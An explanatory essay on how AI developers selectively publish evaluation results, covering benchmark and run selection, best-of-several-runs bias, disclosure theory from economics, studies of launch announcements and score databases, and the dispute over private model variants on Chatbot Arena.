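# Selective publication of AI evaluation results: criteria, expert judgement and public trust

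## What is a curated release of AI evaluation results?

An AI evaluation is a scored test, run under stated conditions, of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The companies that build AI systems run such tests throughout development, and government institutes, universities and private testing groups run others. They publish only part of what they find. A curated release is a set of results that someone has chosen to publish from a larger set of results or attempts. For example, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 after giving its model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The total number of tests, problems or runs attempted, about 4,000 in this case, is the denominator.

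Every developer has to curate to some degree. A complete record would be close to unreadable, because it would include every failed trial run and broken test, and some of its contents could help people do harm. Curation becomes a problem when developers choose which results to publish based on how they came out, which researchers call selective reporting. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a study of how testers write up their work on AI systems, warns that selective reporting can make even a technically rigorous evaluation misleading.

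### Benchmarks, scores, runs and system cards

The simplest kind of evaluation is a capability evaluation, in which a tester asks a model questions and counts the right answers. Several other kinds appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. In red-team tests, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Human uplift studies measure whether people do a task better with the model than with, say, an internet search.

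A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers can run on different models. A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects. A score is the number the scoring rule produces. Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored 86.8% on MMLU.

Scores look simpler than they are. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, break down the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH". MATH is a family of mathematics benchmarks. The figure is the accuracy, or share of correct answers, on a subset of advanced problems in one of those benchmarks, MATH-500. The test doesn't support reading 0.994 as a score for mathematics in general.

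A run is one execution of a test with a particular model version, prompt and set of limits. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI tests models on a collection of unsolved mathematics problems. Under the rules in its *About FrontierMath* (2026), the model gets a Python tool, a command line, web search and up to one million tokens (fragments of words) of output per sample. Language models usually generate answers partly at random, so a second run under the same rules can produce a different result.

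A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards at release. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 is one of 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored for thoroughness.

### From test to headline

NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted guidance that divides benchmark testing into three stages. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises them as choosing the benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Selection can occur at five points, with at least one in each stage. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o, which gave a score of 88.7% on the MMLU benchmark, illustrates them. The evaluation researcher Lawrence Chan set out the choices around that figure in an essay the same year. The model is long out of date, but any developer still faces the same choices.

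A developer's researchers normally decide which tests to run. The International Network advises testers to write down beforehand what each benchmark should measure, and to check whether it is "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too high for it to distinguish between them. The same guidance warns that once testers decide to grade by machine, they drift towards tests that a machine can grade. Tests that nobody runs for this reason are missing from the total against which published results are compared.

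Outside evaluators decide for themselves which models to test. Epoch AI, for example, tests the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and others at its own discretion. Regulators and standards bodies mostly try to influence how testers work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is voluntary, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

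*Which version and settings to use.* OpenAI got 88.7% by prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering, a technique called chain of thought. Chan points out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that the other models in the comparison had answered without it, and that under their conditions GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.5%, so the choice of prompt increased GPT-4o's lead from 0.7 points to 2.2. OpenAI's caption disclosed the technique but did not make clear that the rival scores came from a different one.

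Using different prompts for different models is not necessarily cheating. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to find the prompt that suits it, and the International Network accepts different prompts for this purpose as long as the scoring stays the same. There is also no neutral prompt to use instead. Google's PaLM often did worse with chain-of-thought prompting than without it, so requiring it for every model would have put PaLM at a disadvantage.

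Choosing which version of a model to report works in the same way, whether the model is a rival's or one's own. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with OpenAI's published figures for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo. Chan finds that Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores, but he thinks Anthropic's choice was not unreasonable, given what OpenAI had published. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse than the preview version it had tested earlier. The preview's score therefore overstated the final version's performance.

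The choice of which runs to keep is the hardest to see from outside. Before a final run, testers rewrite prompts because the model refused or misunderstood the task, revise the marking scheme after looking at early answers, and fix bugs. Each change is legitimate, and each produces scores that somebody discards. The International Network asks testers to record what they changed in every iteration, why they changed it, and how the result moved, but readers seldom get that log. Reuel and colleagues limited their reporting format to items likely to leave a trace in published documents, which excluded pilot runs and mid-run changes. The people who run the test therefore decide which runs to keep, often without anyone else looking.

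A developer can curate a release by choosing which scores to report. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, it reported results on six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. This selection also differed from the one OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on Anthropic's other four benchmarks, but does not show that it did.

Reporting also involves deciding what counts as one result. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, and split the task into five steps, from forming the idea to releasing the agent. Experts with access to the model did better on all five steps, and students with access did better on three. OpenAI treated the steps as five separate tests and applied the usual statistical correction for multiple tests, which requires stronger evidence from each. It reported no significant effect.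 Chan argues that the five steps make up a single task, and that the combined improvement was significant. The correction reduces false alarms, but in a test for danger it also makes a reassuring result more likely, and two competent analysts could publish opposite conclusions from the same data.

A developer can curate a release by choosing which number to put in the headline. OpenAI had two true scores for GPT-4o and led with the higher one. An average can mislead even when nobody has chosen between scores. PaLM beat an older OpenAI model on MMLU by 69.6% to 65%, but the older model was substantially better at coding and mathematics, which mattered more to many users.

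By the last two points, researchers usually no longer make the decision alone. Safety staff have reason to ask what a result would teach an attacker, lawyers what the company has promised to keep confidential, and communications staff what the announcement should lead with. Outsiders can rarely tell whose view prevailed. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the post that announced the October release, lists only the company as its author. Outside experts may advise without making the decision. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians on how to release the manuscripts, but the company judged which results were significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Even when a report comes from outside evaluators, readers can't tell who controlled the decision unless they know who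 chose and paid those evaluators. The 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored averaged 0.15 out of 2 on this criterion.

### Four reasons for leaving a result out

A missing result may be unfavourable to the publisher, and whether a high or a low score is unfavourable depends on the test. A developer wants a high score in mathematics and a low one on help with biological weapons, so selective reporting would raise the published mathematics scores and lower the published weapons scores.

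A team may instead withhold a result because it is unreliable or unimportant. The marking may have been faulty, the benchmark may be saturated, or a theorem may be correct but uninteresting. These are legitimate reasons, but they are also the easiest to confuse with the desire to look good. A team is more likely to look for a bug after a surprisingly low score than after a surprisingly high one, so the remaining results will lean in its favour even if every bug it finds is real.

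Some results are dangerous to publish. A detailed account of where a model helped with a weapon, and where it failed, would be useful to someone building one. Staufer and colleagues recommend redacting such results, which means blacking out the sensitive passages and publishing the rest. They recommend this because it is simple and has ample precedent.

Finally, published test questions and answers can end up in the training data of the next model, which may then score well because it was trained on them. Testers call this contamination, and keeping the questions or the answers private reduces it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on previously unseen data.

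Some reasons for withholding results justify withholding more than others. Protecting a test requires keeping its questions secret, but hardly ever its score. Danger can justify withholding methods and details, and occasionally the score, since even the score alone may help an attacker choose a model. A publisher can leave an unreliable or trivial result out of the main text, but could still count it and give the reason in a line. An unfavourable result should never be omitted because it is unfavourable. A developer who cites danger or test security therefore still needs to explain why that reason covers everything withheld.

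### Three things a reader may want assured

A reader of a curated release may first want to know whether each published result is true. A benchmark score is true if the model got that number under the stated settings, and a mathematical proof is correct if its argument holds. Chan thinks developers' specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, even where the headline misleads; GPT-4o, for example, did score 88.7%.

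Another reader wants to know that the published results are representative, meaning that they give a fair picture of all the results. Two OpenAI releases of ten items each show how much this differs from knowing that the results are correct. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, the company ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians, and shared its attempts. Readers knew how many problems the model had tried, but OpenAI warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it called "a selection of ten results", each solving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on one. Even if every proof in the August set is correct, readers can't tell from it how often the model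 failed.

Calling results representative also requires specifying what they represent. If a developer's tests were narrow, the published results can fairly reflect all of them and still be a poor guide to how the model will perform on the work people give it.

The remaining assurance is that the publisher followed its selection criterion, the rule that says which results qualify for publication. Epoch AI has such a rule for its unsolved problems. When the checking program accepts an AI system's solution, Epoch records that on the problem's page, but it adds the solution to the headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Readers can compare the pages with the chart. By contrast, if the rule is "significant enough to publish", nobody can tell whether a publisher followed it without seeing some of the results that were left out.

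A publisher can follow its rule for choosing results and still give a distorted picture. Suppose a company promises to publish every problem its model solves and none that it fails. Even if an auditor confirmed that the company kept its promise and mathematicians confirmed every proof, readers would see only successes.

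## What can a reader infer when only some results are shown?

Suppose a developer publishes ten problems that its model solved but doesn't reveal how many it tried. The success rate would be 50% if it tried 20 problems and 1% if it tried 1,000. The publication would look identical in both cases, so a reader can't work out the success rate from it. For the same reason, readers couldn't work out a success rate from OpenAI's August 2026 selection of ten mathematical results.

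Ten genuine successes prove that the model can sometimes solve problems of that kind, which is enough for some readers. A mathematician who wants to use a theorem the model proved doesn't need to know how many others it failed to prove, but a company deciding whether to run the model on its own problems needs to know the success rate. If each attempt costs $50 and the company's problems are about as hard as the developer's, the company should expect to pay $100 per solution if half of attempts succeed, and $5,000 if one in a hundred does.

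A reader who knows roughly what an attempt costs and what the developer could have spent can estimate the maximum number of attempts. Dividing the number of successes shown by that maximum gives a minimum success rate, but it may be too low to be useful.

A reader needs to know how many attempts a model got at each problem, as well as how many problems there were. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, which are AI systems that work through a programming task in many steps using software tools. They ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. One agent, built on a model called DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average single attempt. With five attempts at each problem, it would solve 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. All three figures are correct, but if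 a developer publishes a list of "solved" problems without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell which of these measures it used.

With enough attempts, even unlikely successes become likely. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on any one attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred. If the developer publishes only the successful attempt, readers may well think the model is reliable at something it almost always fails to do.

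### The best of several runs

Each benchmark score is partly luck. A developer that publishes the highest of several scores tends to pick the luckiest one, so the published number overstates the model's skill even though the model did get that score. This problem doesn't arise with a valid proof, which stays valid however many attempts failed before it.

A short calculation gives the size of the overstatement. Suppose a developer tests k equally skilled versions of a model once each and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the true skill plus random noise from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The standard deviation measures how far a typical score falls from the average.

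With two versions, the higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The average of the two has no bias. The gap is 1.13 standard deviations on average, so the higher score lies about 0.56 standard deviations above the true skill. For larger k the calculation needs an integral, but the idea is the same. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the results are:

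| Versions tested (k) | Expected best score, in standard deviations above true skill | Overstatement with noise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 4.1 points |

Most of the overstatement comes from the first few versions. Going from one version to ten adds 3 points, and going from ten to thirty adds only one more, so a developer can get a flattering score without extensive hidden testing.

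*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows how this bias builds up during a test. It treats each version's running total as a random walk, which goes up or down by chance with every question. When all the versions are equally good, the expected overstatement is the sum of a small contribution from each question. A question contributes most when the running totals are close, because any version could then take the lead, and almost nothing once one version is far ahead.

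Selective reporting can mislead readers even when no one acts in bad faith. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described the same effect in business decisions. If managers estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate, they should expect its actual value to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased. Likewise, a research team that tries ten prompts and honestly reports the one that worked best should expect that prompt to do worse when tested again.

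The noise in real AI tests is large enough for this to matter. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each with two sets of supporting software and at two settings, and ran each combination ten times. The best and worst runs of a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to about 1.8 points. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4. Its best run scored 26.4%, which is 2.5 points above its average; the formula predicts 2.2. Another agent's best run was 1.0 point above its average, compared with a predicted 1.5. Gaps of that size between the predicted and actual values are normal with only ten runs.

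Scores remain noisy even when developers turn off the randomness in a model's answers. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. The Qwen agent still scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero. Tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change a word, and the agent may then take a different approach to the problem.

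Noise is much greater on a single long task than on an average over 500 tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on workplace software, gave several models three runs at an expense reimbursement task. An Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80, but the Qwen model couldn't reliably repeat it. A third model, Doubao, got 0.10 every time. Scores varied most on complex tasks involving several applications, where an early decision can change the rest of the run. A developer that shows only its best run on a long task can therefore overstate a model's ability by far more than the table suggests.

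Small improvements are especially doubtful. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that a reported rise of 2 or 3 points on a coding benchmark could be noise, since most researchers run each agent only once. Publishing only the best results makes such a rise more likely. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally good, and their scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the new model's developer publishes the best of five runs and compares it with a single run of the old model, it should expect an apparent gain of 1.7 points. The same thing happens when a company tests several private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and keeps the best.

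Developers prefer low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and publishing the lowest of ten runs would understate the danger by about 3 points. There is a good case for publishing the highest score instead, because an attacker can also try ten times and keep what works. Best-of-ten scores are acceptable if readers know the score is the best of ten runs and if ten attempts is realistic for the situation they care about.

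The versions usually differ in skill, so the one with the top score tends to be a better model. Suppose true skill and noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points across versions. The best score out of ten will then be about 4.4 points above the average, and about half of that gap will be real. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge. In this example, that means halving the gap between the winning score and the average. Readers of a curated release usually can't do this, because they don't know the average. The developer can correct the problem more easily by running the winning version again and publishing the new score, whatever it is.

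### Why readers don't simply assume the worst

Readers who know that developers prefer to publish good results could treat every missing result as a bad one. Economists have an argument, called unravelling, that under certain conditions this would force developers to publish everything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set it out in separate papers in 1981.

Suppose a developer has one test result, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The developer can publish it or stay silent, but can't lie. The developer wants readers to think as highly of the model as possible.

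1. Readers start by assuming that a silent developer has an average result, 0.5. Any developer with a result above 0.5 then does better by publishing.
2. Readers realise this. They conclude that a silent developer has a result somewhere between 0 and 0.5, which averages 0.25.
3. Developers with results between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by publishing too, so the average for the silent ones falls to 0.125.
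4. The same reasoning repeats until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing.

The result requires no regulation, because each developer publishes to keep readers from thinking its model is worse than it is. If AI evaluation worked this way, developers would rarely report selectively, and readers could safely assume that any missing result was very bad.

However, the argument holds only if publishing is free and readers know that the developer has a result, can trust a published result, and agree on which results are good. Readers also have to draw the right conclusion from silence, and developers have to expect them to.

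That last assumption often fails in AI, since publishing a result can help an attacker or spoil a test. To extend the model, suppose publishing harms the developer by an amount c, in the same units as quality. A developer whose result is exactly at the cut-off t, below which developers stay silent, gets t − c if it publishes. If it stays silent, readers assume its result is the average of everything below the cut-off, t/2. The two are equal when t = 2c, so if c is 0.1, every developer with a result below 0.2 stays silent. Publishing would do each of them real harm, but they are also the developers with the worst results. So even when the reason for withholding is legitimate, readers can't conclude from it alone that the missing results are typical.

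### When readers don't know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

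When an AI developer publishes no score on a test, readers often can't tell whether the model did badly or nobody ran the test. The developer could say that it didn't run the test, but it usually can't prove this.

As in the previous example, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but the developer now has a result only with probability p. It publishes any result above a threshold t and otherwise stays silent. Finding t requires first working out what readers should think when they see nothing.

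A developer may be silent because it has no result, which happens with probability 1 − p. Readers then know nothing about its model, so their best estimate is the overall average, 1/2. Alternatively, it may have a result below t, which happens with probability p × t. Results below t average t/2. Weighting the two averages by their probabilities gives the quality that readers should expect from a silent developer:

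[(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If it weren't, it would pay to move the threshold. Publishing gets it an estimate of t, so t must equal the expression above. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

Its positive solution is

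t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

Putting in numbers shows how the threshold changes as readers become surer that a result exists:

| Probability that the developer has a result (p) | Threshold for publishing (t) | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | nobody hides a result |

Among 1,000 developers with p = 0.5, about 500 have no result, and about 207 have a result below 0.41 and hide it. The remaining 293 publish results that average 0.71, although the average of all the results is 0.5. A reader who took the published results as typical would therefore greatly overestimate the average. It would also be wrong to assume that every silent developer is hiding a poor result, because about 500 of the 707 have no result to publish.

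When p rises to 0.9, only 100 developers have no result and about 216 hide one, so a silent developer is probably hiding a result. Developers hide a smaller share of their results than before, but silence is a stronger reason for suspicion. At p = 1, readers know that every silent developer has a result, and the unravelling argument applies again.

Selective publication also harms honest developers. If a company hasn't run the test, readers estimate its result at 0.41 when p is 0.5 and at 0.24 when p is 0.9, even though its model is on average as good as anyone's. The company would benefit if it could prove that it had no result.

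A missing result is informative when the public knows which tests a developer ran. Chan notes that developers rarely skip standard benchmarks such as MMLU for a new flagship model, so p is close to 1 for those tests and a missing score is suspicious. He also notes that companies commonly emphasise tests they built in-house. Outsiders may not know that such a test exists until the company publishes a good score on it, so they would not notice if the company withheld a bad one. The ten problems of the First Proof mathematics challenge were public, so anyone could have spotted a missing answer.

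Developers can withhold less even if there is only a chance that readers will find out whether they have a result. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models a market in which each investor has some chance of finding out whether a company has received information. The company's threshold for withholding falls steadily as that chance rises. In the simple example with p = 0.5, an even chance that readers will learn whether the developer has a result, though not what it is, lowers the threshold from 0.41 to 0.28. Journalists, former employees and outside testers can all reveal whether a result exists, and a public register of tests would do so systematically.

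Dye's calculation takes p as given, but AI developers decide which tests to run. As long as a developer can withhold a bad result, it has good reason to run another test, because it can publish a high score and lose nothing from a low one. If everyone can see that it ran the test, that advantage disappears. Some developers might then run fewer tests, or run them only in forms that outsiders wouldn't recognise as tests. That would be bad for safety testing, where the developer itself needs to know the results. The risk is probably smaller for tests that engineers have to run anyway to build the product.

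### How people treat silence in an experiment

Both arguments assume that readers reason correctly about what they aren't shown. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game. The sender learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it to the receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

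Receivers knew that the sender had a number, so this was the case of p = 1, where unravelling ought to work. Senders with a 5 should reveal it, then those with a 4, and so on, until only those with a 1 stay silent. Receivers should therefore guess 1 when a sender is silent. A receiver who treated silence as meaningless would guess 3, the middle of the range. If senders always hid 1s and 2s but revealed everything else, the right guess would be 1.5.

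The players didn't behave as the theory predicts. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld. The researchers also asked players what they expected the other side to do. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, and senders who expected more generous guesses withheld more, correctly judging that this would benefit them. Receivers' guesses also fitted their stated beliefs, so they seem to have misjudged the senders rather than been careless in turning a belief into a guess.

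The excessive trust appeared when players didn't get repeated feedback. This matters for AI because the public rarely learns what score a company left out of an announcement, whereas a receiver in a laboratory can find out after each round what the silent sender was hiding. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

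A laboratory game can't show how many readers of AI announcements make this mistake. Some are specialists, and rival developers have an incentive to notice a missing benchmark. But it doesn't take many trusting readers to make withholding worthwhile. In the earlier example, where quality is between 0 and 1, suppose everyone knows that the developer has a result. A third of readers assume that an unpublished result is average, or 0.5, and the rest reason correctly. If the developer cares about the average opinion of all its readers, it will hide any result below 0.25, even though the sceptical readers aren't fooled.

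### When a selected result is more informative than a random one

Selection can also help the reader, as Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show in *Strategic Sample Selection*. They compare a person who sees n results drawn at random with one who sees the n highest results from a larger set of k. In one example, an examiner can either set questions at random or let the candidate choose the best ones from a longer list. Whether the examiner learns more from the candidate's choice depends on the shape of the noise distribution.

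If the noise in scores is normally distributed, a reader who knows that a score is the best of ten runs can estimate the true score more accurately than from a single random run. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, but the reader can subtract that bias, and the score's own standard deviation is only 0.59 times that of a single run. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the reader can subtract 3.1 points and will typically be off by about 1.2 points, compared with 2 points for a single random run.

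Exponential noise has the opposite effect. It has a long upper tail, so an occasional run scores much higher by luck. The best score of ten depends heavily on whether such a run occurred, and its standard deviation is 1.24 times that of a single run. Even a reader who corrects properly for the selection therefore learns less from the best of ten than from one run chosen at random.

Di Tillio and colleagues state the general condition for a single published result in terms of F(x), the probability that the noise is no greater than x. More selection helps if the logarithm of −log F is concave (its graph bends downwards) and hurts if the graph bends upwards. Normal and logistic noise meet the condition for helping. With Gumbel noise, whose upper tail is fatter than the normal's, the graph is straight and selection makes no difference. Normal noise also meets their stricter condition for publishing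 several top results at once. With normal noise, the best result from an unlimited number of runs would in principle reveal the model's skill exactly.

An average over hundreds of separate benchmark questions has roughly normal noise, so the favourable case is plausible there. It describes a single long task much less well, since an agent may get nearly full marks on one run and nothing on the next.

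The reader also needs to know how the results were selected, because publishing the top n results differs from truncation, which means publishing every result above a fixed bar. Di Tillio and colleagues find that, with normal or logistic noise, truncation leaves the reader worse off than random results would, while picking the highest results leaves the reader better off. Under truncation, a weak model's rare successes and a strong model's ordinary ones must clear the same bar, so the published results look more alike than the models are. A company that releases whatever it considers significant enough is closer to applying a bar than to publishing a fixed number of top results.

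The comparison is also only between one selected score and one random score, and a reader would learn still more from seeing all the scores. The average of ten runs with 2-point noise is typically off by only 0.6 points, half the error of the corrected best score. But complete disclosure takes more work to produce and check. Di Tillio and colleagues show that, in that case, a reader can sometimes do better by committing in advance to look at only a fixed number of results and letting the other side choose them. Mathematicians who can check ten proofs but not a thousand might reasonably ask for the best ten, as long as they know how many the model attempted.

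Readers get these benefits only if they know that the results were selected, and from how many. If they don't know whether a score is the best of two runs or the best of thirty, they can't tell whether to subtract 1.1 points or 4.1. That 3-point uncertainty is larger than the 2-point noise in a single random run.

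## How selective are the results developers publish?

Nobody outside an AI company can count the results it doesn't publish, so the share of evaluations that developers publish is unknown. Researchers have instead looked for signs of selection in launch announcements, score databases and leaderboards. On one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, they also counted some tests that developers hadn't announced.

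### Which benchmarks appear in launch announcements

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded by hand every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced new models in 2025. The 11 included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and four Chinese developers. Together they released 139 models and mentioned at least one benchmark when announcing 112 of them. They mentioned 231 different benchmarks in total.

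The developers reported few of the same benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63%) were used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from a US school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%. A customer comparing new models from two companies would often find few tests that both had reported.

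Some omissions have innocent causes. The sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, and developers have no reason to report a mathematics score for a video model. Developers also had little time to adopt benchmarks released in the autumn. Baack and colleagues couldn't see the scores that companies left out, so they can't say whether those scores were worse.

Judging by their figures, a missing score rarely stands out. Chan's observation that developers seldom skip standard benchmarks may still hold for flagship models, but across all releases, readers can count on seeing almost no benchmark. A developer can therefore drop a weak result with little risk that anyone will ask about it.

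Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was built to measure coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from coding to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". These labels aren't false, since coding problems take reasoning, but they let a company put a good score under whatever heading suits the launch.

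During 2025, developers' announcements included fewer results in mathematics, coding and general reasoning and more on agentic tasks, such as planning and using software tools. This shift partly reflects what companies were building, but it makes progress harder to follow because comparing a model with its predecessor requires results for both on the same test.

Companies also report more tests that they made themselves. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used to test its own models, ten of them from OpenAI. About half of the 36 came out in 2025.

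Developers seem to give less weight to a benchmark's quality than one might hope. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, had answers that published research contradicted. More than 60% of the test's mentions in 2025 announcements came after that report.

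### What comes with a score, and who produced it

Reuel and colleagues built a much larger collection for their Evaluation Cards project, with 101,843 results contributed by 30 organisations and covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The project's software files each score under its exact benchmark, subset and metric. It then checks whether a reader could repeat the test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

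To count as repeatable, a result must be reported with at least the temperature setting and the maximum output length. Results from tests of agents also need the supporting software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one required item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. No agentic result came with its plan or its limits, so a reader couldn't tell how much time or money the agent had, or how many steps it could take.

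For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection had reports from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none. The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the items in the project's 28-field form, which asks for details such as the test's purpose, scoring rules and known limitations.

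These figures probably overstate how much developers leave out. Much of the collection comes from leaderboards and automatic conversion of other databases, which may have missed settings that a company disclosed in a footnote. But people who rely on those databases still lack the information, whether the developer or the database left it out.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, and that party was usually not the developer. Developers were the sole source for 15.1% of agentic results, 12.5% of results on general benchmarks and 0.8% of safety results. The low safety figure could mean that outsiders do most safety testing, or that the collection misses results buried in developers' system cards.

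In 181 cases, more than one organisation had published a score on the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for random variation between runs, and the organisations may have used different settings. Without those settings, a reader can't tell whether either factor explains a difference or whether somebody picked a flattering run.

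### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena users compare two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns millions of these votes into a score for each AI model. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. They also identified the companies behind the anonymous models in a smaller sample, collected between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta's total was 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. A developer could see the scores of all its variants and release only the best, and the site didn't publish the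 other scores.

Singh and colleagues couldn't get the private variants' scores, so they estimated the advantage in two other ways. One was a simulation, which is not much help because its result depends on how much they assume the variants differ. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

Their experiment on the site is more informative. Several of them work at the AI company Cohere, which submitted two identical copies of one of its models without telling the site's operators they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and models from four other companies or labs ranked between them. Cohere then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

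The site's operators, who now call it Arena, disputed much of this. They pointed out that the identical copies' scores lay within each other's margins of error. They also said the simulation used an arbitrary figure for the variation between models. By their own analysis, testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the bias disappears as new votes come in.

Arena is right that the two copies' scores were statistically indistinguishable, but noise inflates the highest of several scores. The margins on the two copies' scores were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, and Meta's 27 variants had been equally good with scores as noisy as these, the highest would have been about 20 points too high on average. That inflation is well below the 100 points in the simulation and, as Arena says, would shrink with more votes.

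Arena also argued that helping developers find their best model is good because most gains come from real improvements. That is reasonable if people end up using the winning variant, but the Llama 4 Maverick variant that Meta submitted was customised to please human voters and was not the one it released to the public. Arena later said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the public version to the site.

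The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was a secret privilege. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, already said that developers could test unreleased models anonymously. Arena says all developers had the same access and that it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests the old rules hadn't made this clear. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because Cohere competes on the leaderboard and Arena runs it.

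The rules have changed since then. By September 2025 the site, then called LMArena, expressly allowed all developers to test several variants before release. It also marked the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until enough people had voted on it after release. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* newly required developers who want a leaderboard score before their model is generally available to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. Arena takes the score down if it isn't.

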